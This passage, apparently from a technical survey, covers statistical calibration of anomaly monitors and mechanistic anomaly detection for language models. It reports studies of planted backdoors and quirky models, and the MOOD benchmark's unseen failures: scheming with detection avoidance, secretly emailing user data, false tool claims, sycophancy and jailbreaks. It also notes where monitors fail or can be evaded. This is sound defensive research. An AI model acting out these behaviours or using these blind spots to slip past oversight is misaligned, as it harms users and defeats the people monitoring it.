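Testing on separate data made the p-values correct for every method but, as usual, reduced power. Hein and colleagues therefore also tried a rotation like Lei's, with five parts instead of ten. The p-values were better but still too small for the bins. A large chance excess usually appears in several parts, so training on four parts often selects a bin that is also too full in the fifth. If all five rounds select the same bin, adding up their counts gives the same result as not splitting. Using more parts increased the error. The same dependence may explain why Lei's ten-part test needed a correction.

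Hein and colleagues also tried early stopping, which ends training once performance on separate validation data stops improving. On the Gaussian data, it removed the remaining error for neural networks with five parts. It did not fix the decision trees, because their outputs are averages over the training data and include that data's chance excesses no matter how early training stops.

On simulated collisions with a hidden particle, the ranking was reversed, and classifiers trained on all the data separated the particle from the background best, while those trained on half did worst. Early stopping also hurt the neural networks, because they sometimes learned the signal only after about 40 rounds of training, and stopping usually restored a version from the first ten. Hein and colleagues favour the five-part rotation with a correction for the small remaining error. They assume throughout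 that the distribution of normal data is known, which is a much stronger assumption for activations than for their simulations.

Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons prefer replicas whenever the model takes little enough compute to retrain. Each replica undergoes the same search as the real batch, so the p-value already accounts for the search, and no data have to be set aside. They add that limiting a model's flexibility makes the problem smaller. SparKer, for example, has only a few kernels, so it can respond to only a few separate chance excesses.

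Replicas correct only for the search that the analyst repeats on them. An analyst who tries eight layers, three ways of combining tokens and six kernel widths runs 144 tests, and has to run all of them on each replica. If the analyst adds another layer after seeing a disappointing result, the calibration no longer covers the whole search. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons therefore ask analysts to state exactly what they searched.

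They also recommend separating screening from confirmation. A broad search flags anything above 3 standard deviations after correction, and a second test checks that specific anomaly on new data. An operator could do the same by recording the region that a batch test flagged and counting activations there in the next batch. This second test covers only one region, so it needs no further correction.

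### Testing every hour

Repeating a test over time creates the same problem. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise at least one false alarm on

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%$$

of anomaly-free days, if the hours are independent. To reduce this to 5% of days, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most $0.05/24$, or 0.0021. This is below the floor for 300 replicas, so a test with only that many could never raise an alarm. It would need at least 479.

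An operator may instead keep adding to one growing batch and test it after each addition. Successive tests share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but with enough tests a normal batch will eventually cross any fixed threshold. In clinical trials, statisticians plan the tests in advance and divide the permitted 5% chance of a false positive among them. This is awkward when monitoring has no planned end.

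E-values allow unlimited looks. An e-value is a non-negative number $E$ calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 when there is no anomaly:

$$\mathbb{E}[E]\le 1 .$$

A monitor can work like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of capital and bets against the claim that the data are normal, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If the data are normal, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An operator can therefore check the capital after every activation and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor.

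Suppose a region normally holds 1% of activations, and we bet that its share has risen to 2%. Each activation inside the region multiplies the capital by $0.02/0.01=2$, and each one outside multiplies it by $0.98/0.99\approx0.99$. If the share is still 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it is 2%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.0039 per activation on average, and the capital reaches 20 after roughly 770 activations.

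This freedom reduces power. Suppose we look only once, after 800 activations. An ordinary test at 5% raises an alarm if at least 14 are in the region, and it detects the rise to 2% about 73% of the time. The capital reaches 20 only if at least 16 are in the region, which happens about 53% of the time. The e-value is stricter than necessary for a single look, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

The bet must also be reasonably accurate. If the share rises only to 1.4%, the capital tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. We can spread the starting capital over many bets, since an average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they are correlated. The smaller bets account for the look-elsewhere effect, but each must grow more to raise an alarm. With equal bets on 100 regions, the winning bet has to grow by a factor of 2,000 instead of 20, which takes about 1,900 activations.

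Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons consider e-values suitable for real-time anomaly detection but see little reason to use them on a fixed dataset when replicas can be used for calibration. They also say that nobody yet knows how to build powerful e-values when the anomaly is unspecified. Spreading the bets across several possible anomalies only partly solves this, because someone still has to list them.

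### What calibration cannot cover

All these methods assume that new normal data behave like the calibration data. In practice, this assumption can fail. If harmless changes raise the share of activations in the region to 2%, the capital will reach 20 just as surely as if an attacker had caused the rise.

The calibration data may contain anomalies. Suppose 0.5% of the held-out cases are anomalies with very high scores, and the operator sets the threshold that 1% of held-out cases exceed. Half of those cases are anomalies, so only about 0.5% of normal cases exceed the threshold. The false-alarm rate is lower than stated, but recall also falls because the threshold is higher. At 1% contamination, the threshold lies at the lower edge of the anomalies' own scores. Contamination harms a batch test even more, because the test finds no difference if the reference set and the batch contain the same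 share of the same anomalies.

Activations may also be correlated. Tokens from one conversation resemble each other, and so do conversations that users start from the same template. If a batch contains 100 tokens from each conversation, and any two tokens from a conversation have a correlation of 0.1 in whether they fall in a region, the variance of the count is

$$1+99\times 0.1=10.9$$

times what it would be for independent tokens. A test that ignores this and aims for a 5% false-alarm rate would have an actual rate of about 31%. The remedy is to resample or shuffle whole conversations instead of tokens, or whole users if their conversations are alike. This leaves far fewer independent cases.

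Finally, the distribution of normal data drifts as users, topics and languages change. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian and their mean rises by 0.3 standard deviations after calibration. A detector set to flag 1% of normal cases will now flag 2.1%. One set to flag 6 in a million will flag about 23 in a million, a larger proportional increase. A batch test is even more sensitive to drift, because it can detect a small shift that all the cases share.

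If the mix of inputs has changed but nothing else has, an operator can reweight the held-out scores. For example, if Swahili conversations have grown from 1% to 5% of harmless traffic, each held-out Swahili score should count five times and every other score 0.96 times. *ConfHit* (2026) cites versions of conformal p-values for such shifts, both for single cases and for many tests at once. But reweighting needs enough Swahili conversations in the held-out set, and it cannot correct for a language missing from that set. Recalibrating on last week's traffic would cover new languages, but the detector would then treat an attack that began last week as normal.

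### Allowing for an uncertain reference

Physicists know their reference is imperfect, so they include its likely errors in the test. The nuisance parameters described earlier let the reference vary within limits, and a discrepancy counts as evidence only if no permitted variation can explain it.

Suppose that, according to the reference, 1% of normal activations fall in a single region, with an uncertainty of 0.05 percentage points, and that anomalies add another 0.1 points. In a batch of $N$ activations, the excess is $0.001N$, the random error is $\sqrt{0.01N}$ and the error from the reference is $0.0005N$. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors.

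| Batch size | Excess | Random error | Error from the reference | Significance if the reference were exact | Significance with its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 32 | 50 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 2.0 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations. The excess cannot exceed 2 standard deviations, however large the batch, because it grows at the same rate as the error from the reference. Beyond about 100,000 activations, improving the reference helps more than adding data.

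Physicists reduce the uncertainty with measurements in control regions, where they expect no signal. They also simulate how each known error would change the data. To do the same for activations, an operator would first list the benign shifts they expect, such as new languages, longer conversations or a revised system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They would need activations at several strengths of each shift, for example from machine-translated prompts, and a separate measurement of how far each shift has gone, such as a count of the languages in current traffic. A random sample of recent conversations that people have checked could serve as the control region. The replicas would then have to cover every plausible combination of shifts, since a p-value that is correct for one mix of traffic may be wrong for another.

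A test that allows for a benign shift becomes less sensitive to anomalies that resemble that shift. For example, if the test allows the share of Swahili inputs to vary, it may miss a rise in harmful requests written in Swahili.

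## Detecting when a model reaches its answer in a different way

An AI model can reach a normal-looking answer through an unusual internal process. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for such cases. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of determining what a model has worked out internally when its output may be misleading. A mechanistic anomaly is an input that the model processes unusually, whether or not the input or output looks unusual.

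### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the security cameras will show. In the reference set, the cameras always show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts the usual images, so checking its output doesn't reveal the theft. But the images now look normal because the robber built a convincing fake, not because the diamond is still there.

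Looking for unusual inputs doesn't solve the problem. An input detector would flag a power cut that dims the vault's lights for the first time, even though the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason. It would miss the theft if the robber's visit began like any other.

ARC planned to find an explanation for the model's normal predictions and then test whether that explanation also accounts for a new prediction. This requires a formal definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have, and a way to find explanations for large networks, which Christiano thought might be impossible.

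Christiano suggested backdoors as a simpler test case, because researchers who plant a trigger know which inputs activate the abnormal mechanism. The detector only has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. He expected this to be far easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor without seeing any triggered inputs. He also wanted tests in which the difference between mechanisms is less artificial. For example, a model may say that at least one of two statements is true because it accepts the first or because it accepts the second.

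Most experiments so far have used ordinary anomaly scores to look for unusual activations instead of searching for explanations. This approach assumes that a different mechanism produces unusual activations.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) built models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, training them to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it mentioned Bob.

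For addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. The model should call "12 + 14 = 26" true for Alice and false for Bob, who expects 36. Both characters reject "12 + 14 = 50", so Bob is not always wrong. The output is "true" or "false" under either rule, so it doesn't show which rule the model used.

The reference set contained only Alice's easiest questions, and the detector had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. This imitates the case where people can verify answers only to easy questions. It also adds a benign shift, because hard questions may produce unusual activations even for Alice.

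The detector had a probe at each layer, trained to predict Alice's answers, and applied Mahalanobis distance to the combined probe outputs from all layers. It used answer labels but no examples of Bob. Mallen and Belrose report an AUROC of 0.94. EleutherAI later reported an average of 0.95 in a progress update, and nearly 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

One possible reason for this success is that the model still computes the right answers to Bob's questions. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions predicted the correct answers to Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output. The probes worked best in the middle layers, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's faulty output. Bob's questions may therefore produce an unusual pattern of probe outputs across layers.

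### More names and a second model

The early detector could also have succeeded by noticing that the name Alice was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, so every test name was new to the detector.

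This made detection harder. On Mistral 7B, the extra names lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance or failed to improve it on every set of questions except modular addition. Johnston and colleagues then tried many detectors on Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the detectors' average and best AUROC for seven of the question sets.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
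|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Llama's low figures on the hemisphere, implication and science questions are uninformative, because it had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob and so there was little to detect. But it had learned Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, where the best detectors reached only 0.58 and 0.74.

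Another problem is that over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Nearly every test question therefore differed from the reference set, whichever character was answering.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. In a second update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging, because a model can apparently develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. It also said it was giving this work lower priority.

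The detectors responded to more than the final answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they give different answers. However, the model has to recognise a Bob-like name before it can apply Bob's rule, so we can't tell from these scores whether a detector responded to the name or the faulty reasoning.

### Why some differences stayed hidden

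The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations largely explained which cases the detectors could find. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' means and the denominator is the total variance of all their activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

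These limits are close to what the earlier formula gives for independent coordinates, where a shift of $\delta$ raises the squared distance by $\delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations. Here $\delta^2$ is about $Sd$, so with 4,096 coordinates the increase is about 0.45 standard deviations at $S=0.01$ and 4.5 at $S=0.1$, which would give AUROCs of about 0.62 and over 0.99.

But even $S=0.01$ would be a shift of 6.4 standard deviations along the right direction, which a classifier trained on labeled examples could easily find. Real activations are correlated, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

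### Other features gave similar results

Johnston and colleagues also looked for features that describe the model's reasoning better than raw activations do. They used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of the network behaved differently. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they estimated the effect of replacing the head's output with its average. These estimates indicate which heads influenced the answer, which is closer to Christiano's idea of a reason than raw activations are.

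They also tried normalizing flows and sparse autoencoders, both trained on the Llama model before it learned Bob's rules. The table gives average AUROCs over the question sets.

| Features | Anomaly score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
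| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Normalizing flow | Density under the flow | – | 0.58 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.74 |
| Sparse features | Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | – | 0.73 |
| Sparse features | Number of features never active in the reference set | – | 0.74 |

None of these features consistently beat Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Most detectors also succeeded and failed on the same cases. Across question sets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. Sparse features therefore added little information here.

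Attribution was more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, and occasionally did better than chance where activations failed. On Mistral, it was notably better at the implication questions. Simply combining it with activations did not raise overall performance, but an operator might run it separately to check for different kinds of failure.

### Using the unlabelled test batch

Access to the whole test batch helped more than changing the features. Johnston and colleagues gave some detectors all the test activations without marking which were Bob's. The best of these, called quantum entropy, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. In EleutherAI's first update, the best average on Mistral was 0.87 among detectors that scored each case without access to the rest.

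Quantum entropy scores each activation separately rather than testing the batch as a whole. It rescales the test batch so that normal activations would have variance 1 in every direction, then finds the directions in which the batch has variance above 1. An activation scores highly if it is far from the reference mean, especially along the direction with the most variance.

This method benefits from having many anomalies of the same kind. If a fraction $\pi$ of the batch moves by $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction, the variance there becomes

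$$1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^2 .$$

With a shift of 5, the variance rises to 7.25 if half the batch is anomalous, but to 1.25 if only 1% of it is. Estimation errors in thousands of directions can easily hide an increase that small. Bob's questions were common in these tests and all followed one rule, so the advantage may not extend to rare or varied anomalies.

Using the batch did not always help either. On Mistral, a likelihood-ratio score reached 0.83 with the batch and a Gaussian mixture reached 0.78, both lower than the local outlier factor reached without it.

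### Comparing responses to small parameter changes

Detectors that look for unusual activations lose their guarantees when a model or an attacker has adapted to them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore make many small changes to the model's parameters instead, and check whether the model's behaviour on a new input changes in the same way as its behaviour on trusted inputs.

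They measure the response by the loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to a given answer. For a new input, they compute the loss on the answer the unaltered model gave, so they don't need to know the correct one.

Suppose four slightly altered copies of a model have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a trusted input. On a new input, the same copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.99, which suggests that both answers depend on the same parameters. On another input, the losses are 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Their correlation with the losses on the trusted input is −0.06, so the trusted input does not account for the model's behaviour there.

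The score is the average correlation with all trusted inputs,

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big),$$

where $T$ is the trusted set, $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ stands for the altered parameters. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The altered copies come from a random walk near the trained parameters $w^*$. Each step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(b\,\nabla L(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t .$$

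The term with $\nabla L$ keeps the loss low on a separate set of clean inputs, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$, so the altered models still work reasonably well on normal inputs. The last term adds random noise, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $b$ sets the weight given to the loss.

For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\nabla\ell(x)^{T}\,\Sigma_w\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

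where each gradient lists how strongly a loss depends on every parameter, and $\Sigma_w$ describes how the random walk varies the parameters. If two inputs depend on separate directions of change, this product is near zero. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to use directions with little effect on normal inputs, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and someone would notice.

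They checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters that reads handwritten digits. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for images with a trigger. In their theory, detection succeeds when a certain ratio exceeds 1. The measured ratio was 1.15, which supports the argument by a small margin. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

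### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with up to seven kinds of backdoor on each of four datasets. They used the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\text{fall in attack success})-\max(0,\text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2}.$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the best version of functional attribution that judges each input separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A version that also compared the test inputs with each other reached 0.97.

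When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.70. Part of this drop may be due to weaker attacks, since the rating can't be high if an attack rarely works.

It is hard to tell from these ratings how many false alarms an operator would see. A detector that stops every attack but rejects 14% of clean inputs could score 0.93, and so could one that stops 91% of attacks and rejects 5% of clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which test inputs have triggers.

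The language model experiments use a planted backdoor that makes the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. The trigger is a tag in the prompt in the simple version and a user biography describing a software engineer in the contextual version. The table compares AUROCs with those of detectors based on activations.

| Backdoor and training examples | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
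|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1,024 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, 4,096 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, 1,024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, 16,384 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method's advantage is clearest on the contextual backdoor, because the prompt contains no strange tag and Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance. But the output is conspicuous in all these tests, and a text filter could catch the fixed phrase, so the results don't yet show that the method can detect when a normal-looking answer has an abnormal cause.

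The Alice and Bob models are a fairer test of that. Functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly on addition problems, even though both answer only "true" or "false". However, this result came from the version of the method that compares test inputs with each other, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Addition was also easy for the detectors of Johnston and colleagues, the best of which had an AUROC of 1.00 with harder questions. A test on Llama's population or sentiment questions would be more informative.

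The language tests used only 313 clean prompts. Even if none of them had caused a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 1%.

### Cost and limits of functional attribution

Scoring one input requires running every altered copy of the model on it. With 1,000 copies, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a powerful graphics card. Methods based on activations took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. Checking a million conversations a day with the Llama model would occupy about 300 H100s.

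Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation detector that needs little compute, then using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. If the first detector flagged 1% of the million conversations, three cards would be enough. But the combination would miss any anomaly that the first detector missed. Using fewer altered copies would also save time. Results stabilized at about 250 copies on one image backdoor, but the language experiments did not include a similar comparison.

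With only 50 trusted images, the method reached an AUROC of 0.988 on the same image backdoor. However, the operator has to trust how the model processed these inputs, and correct outputs alone don't establish that. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the average correlation, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares the input with each class of image separately. When the trusted images were contaminated with a different trigger instead, AUROC barely changed.

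Functional attribution also reacts to unfamiliar inputs. In a classifier of animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers formed separate groups from ordinary images. The method is therefore useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, although it did not consistently beat existing methods, and a harmless shift in the inputs could cause false alarms. Keenan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in language models or test their method against an attacker who had adapted to it.

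### Finding directions in the weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan still monitor activations, but they use the model's weights to choose which directions to monitor. This avoids having to find a few relevant directions among thousands without examples of the anomaly.

Their method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Many layers multiply an activation $a$ by a table of weights $W$. Fine-tuning changes the result by $\Delta W a$, where

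$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}.$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts and ranks them by size $\sigma_i$. Part $i$ measures how much the activation points along $v_i$ and adds a proportional amount of $u_i$ to the output. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a trigger, one of the largest parts may produce that response.

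Zhong and Raghunathan give a simplified reason to expect this. If training repeatedly adjusts a weight matrix to change its output on one fixed input $v$, every update is some vector multiplied by $v^T$. The sum of the updates is therefore also a single vector multiplied by $v^T$, however many steps the training takes.

WeightWatch keeps the 20 largest directions $u_i$ for each of two weight matrices in every layer. It then processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of length. WeightWatch flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

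The false-alarm rate has a simple upper bound. After $n-1$ normal conversations, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the probability of any false alarm is therefore at most $2t/n$. WeightWatch leaves out the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, and the bound is about 5% after 45,000 conversations. The actual rates were much lower, probably because many directions reach new extremes on the same conversations and WeightWatch allows a small margin around each range.

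Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of fine-tuning method and trigger type. In each, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They measured false alarms on held-out conversations and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Fine-tuning method | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms, conversations | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
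| Small added weight tables, five trigger types | 27% to 100% | 67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% | 0.20% to 0.39% |
| All weights, three trigger types | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% | 0.07% to 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning, one trigger type | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93% to 100%, but one combination reached only 67%. They suggest that its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. Retraining with rarer words raised the detection rate before the reply from 27% to 53%. But the rate by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words don't fully explain the failure.

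The low false-alarm rate on MMLU is encouraging because the exam questions came from a different source than the calibration conversations. Chen and colleagues' sparse-feature detector raised many more false alarms on harmless inputs from new sources. WeightWatch may do better because it ignores directions that fine-tuning barely changed.

WeightWatch also detected questions about topics that developers had trained models to forget. It flagged 91% of such questions in a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% in one trained not to produce harmful content. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%. The false alarm rate stayed below 1.8%.

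### What WeightWatch needs

WeightWatch needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base model. A company that fine-tunes an open model has both, but a customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model can't use the method. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected every trigger in some models and did little better than chance in others. Comparing the two models also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

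The operator doesn't need the fine-tuning data or any triggered prompts, but the ordinary conversations must not contain the trigger, because a single triggered conversation could widen the recorded ranges enough to hide later ones. This can also happen during monitoring, since WeightWatch widens the range after each alarm. To prevent it, an operator would have to keep flagged conversations out of the update until someone has checked them.

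An alarm also doesn't mean the new behaviour is harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three popular chat models and found directions related to emoji, mathematics and prompts for an image generator. A harmless skill that fine-tuning added could set off an alarm the first time someone uses it.

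## Monitoring a deployed language model

An alarm may come from an attack or from the first use of a harmless new skill, so an operator has to investigate it. Monitoring software collects activations from live traffic and scores them one at a time or in batches. The most unusual conversations go to a slower automatic check or a human reviewer. If the reviewer finds a conversation harmless, the operator adds its activations to the reference set so that similar conversations stop causing alarms.

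### From traffic to review

Storage limits what the pipeline can keep. At two bytes per number, one last-token vector from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8 kilobytes, so storing one for each of a million conversations takes about 8 gigabytes. Storing the vectors for every token at every layer would take about 260 megabytes for a single 1,000-token conversation.

The operator has to store the text of each conversation along with its activations, because a reviewer can't judge a conversation from activation vectors. When the operator updates the model, the old reference set no longer applies, because the new version produces different activations for the same text. The operator can build a new reference set by running the new version on the stored conversations.

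A batch test usually raises an alarm after the conversations have ended, so it can only prompt an investigation. But if reviewers find a new kind of misuse, they can label examples of it and train a supervised probe to block later cases individually.

Recent papers on deployed monitors describe trained classifiers. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), developers typically combine safety training with a separate classifier that reads the traffic and can block it, and they can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that content moderation typically relies on classifiers that predict how harmful a prompt or reply is. Neither paper establishes whether any developer also compares activations with a reference set. A developer might keep such a defence private to avoid helping attackers.

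### The MOOD benchmark

It is hard to test whether a monitor can catch unforeseen failures, because developers have trained existing guard models on most of the known ones. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 labelled training conversations. The prompts come from a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. A language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model rated the harm in each conversation to label it safe or unsafe.

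Seven test sets contain kinds of misbehaviour that the training data leave out:

- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant complies with prompts written to get around safety training.
- **False claims about tools:** the assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed function call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone else.
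- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling replies:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions.

For scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies, the prompts resemble those in the training data and only the assistant's part is unusual.

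Feng and colleagues used a language model to check whether these failures were new by searching for them in samples of the training data. The model reported matches in at most 4% of each sample, except for controlling replies, where it reported 7.8%. They attribute most matches to mistakes by this model. However, controlling replies are also the new kind of failure that their guard models recognise best.

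The monitor adds a weighted anomaly score to the guard model's score and flags any conversation whose total exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of familiar safe conversations are flagged. One anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token activation. The other is the text's perplexity under a language model trained on safe conversations. Neither uses the activations of the assistant that wrote the reply, so MOOD tests whether a transcript is unusual by a second model's measure but does not test whether the assistant's own activations would reveal a hidden motive.

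The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The last row gives the share of harmless Swahili conversations that each monitor flagged.

| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
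| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the above | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both scores raised average recall by 7 points, mostly by catching more jailbreaks and scheming. No combination reached 10% recall on insecure code or on either kind of tool deception, and adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance lowered recall on all three. An appendix to the paper gives averages about a point lower for the two combinations that include the Mahalanobis distance (43.1% and 44.8%) and doesn't explain the difference.

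Other kinds of monitor did worse. Average recall fell to 37.1% when the monitor took the highest score from five guard models instead of using one, because the five nearly always agreed. A model that rated each conversation against written rules had an average recall of 18.2%. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, so keeping false alarms to 1% required a strict threshold.

Adding the Mahalanobis distance improved results on all six models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7% with both anomaly scores, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 36.0% without either. Feng and colleagues cite this comparison when they claim that anomaly detection can help more than using a guard model 20 times as large. Adding both scores gained only 0.4 points on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and they suspect that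 their training settings did not suit it.

### More varied labels

An operator could instead train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven new kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh. On Gemma 2 9B, recall on the kind left out averaged 52%. The original guard model averaged 31% on the same seven kinds, or 39% with both anomaly scores added.

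Some of this gain comes from overlap between the test sets, since training on one kind of tool deception helps a model detect the other. To allow for this, they trained six guard models, each with one extra kind of example, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model trained on all six kinds did much better than this on hidden tool use (41% against 24%) and scheming (82% against 58%). It did about as well or worse on most other kinds, so they conclude that varied training data alone is not a reliable solution.

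The comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage because each of the six models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%. Varied labels may therefore help more than the comparison suggests, and an operator who has them should use them before relying on an anomaly score. Neither approach worked on insecure code, where the guard model trained on the other six kinds caught only 1.9%.

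### Which failures stand out

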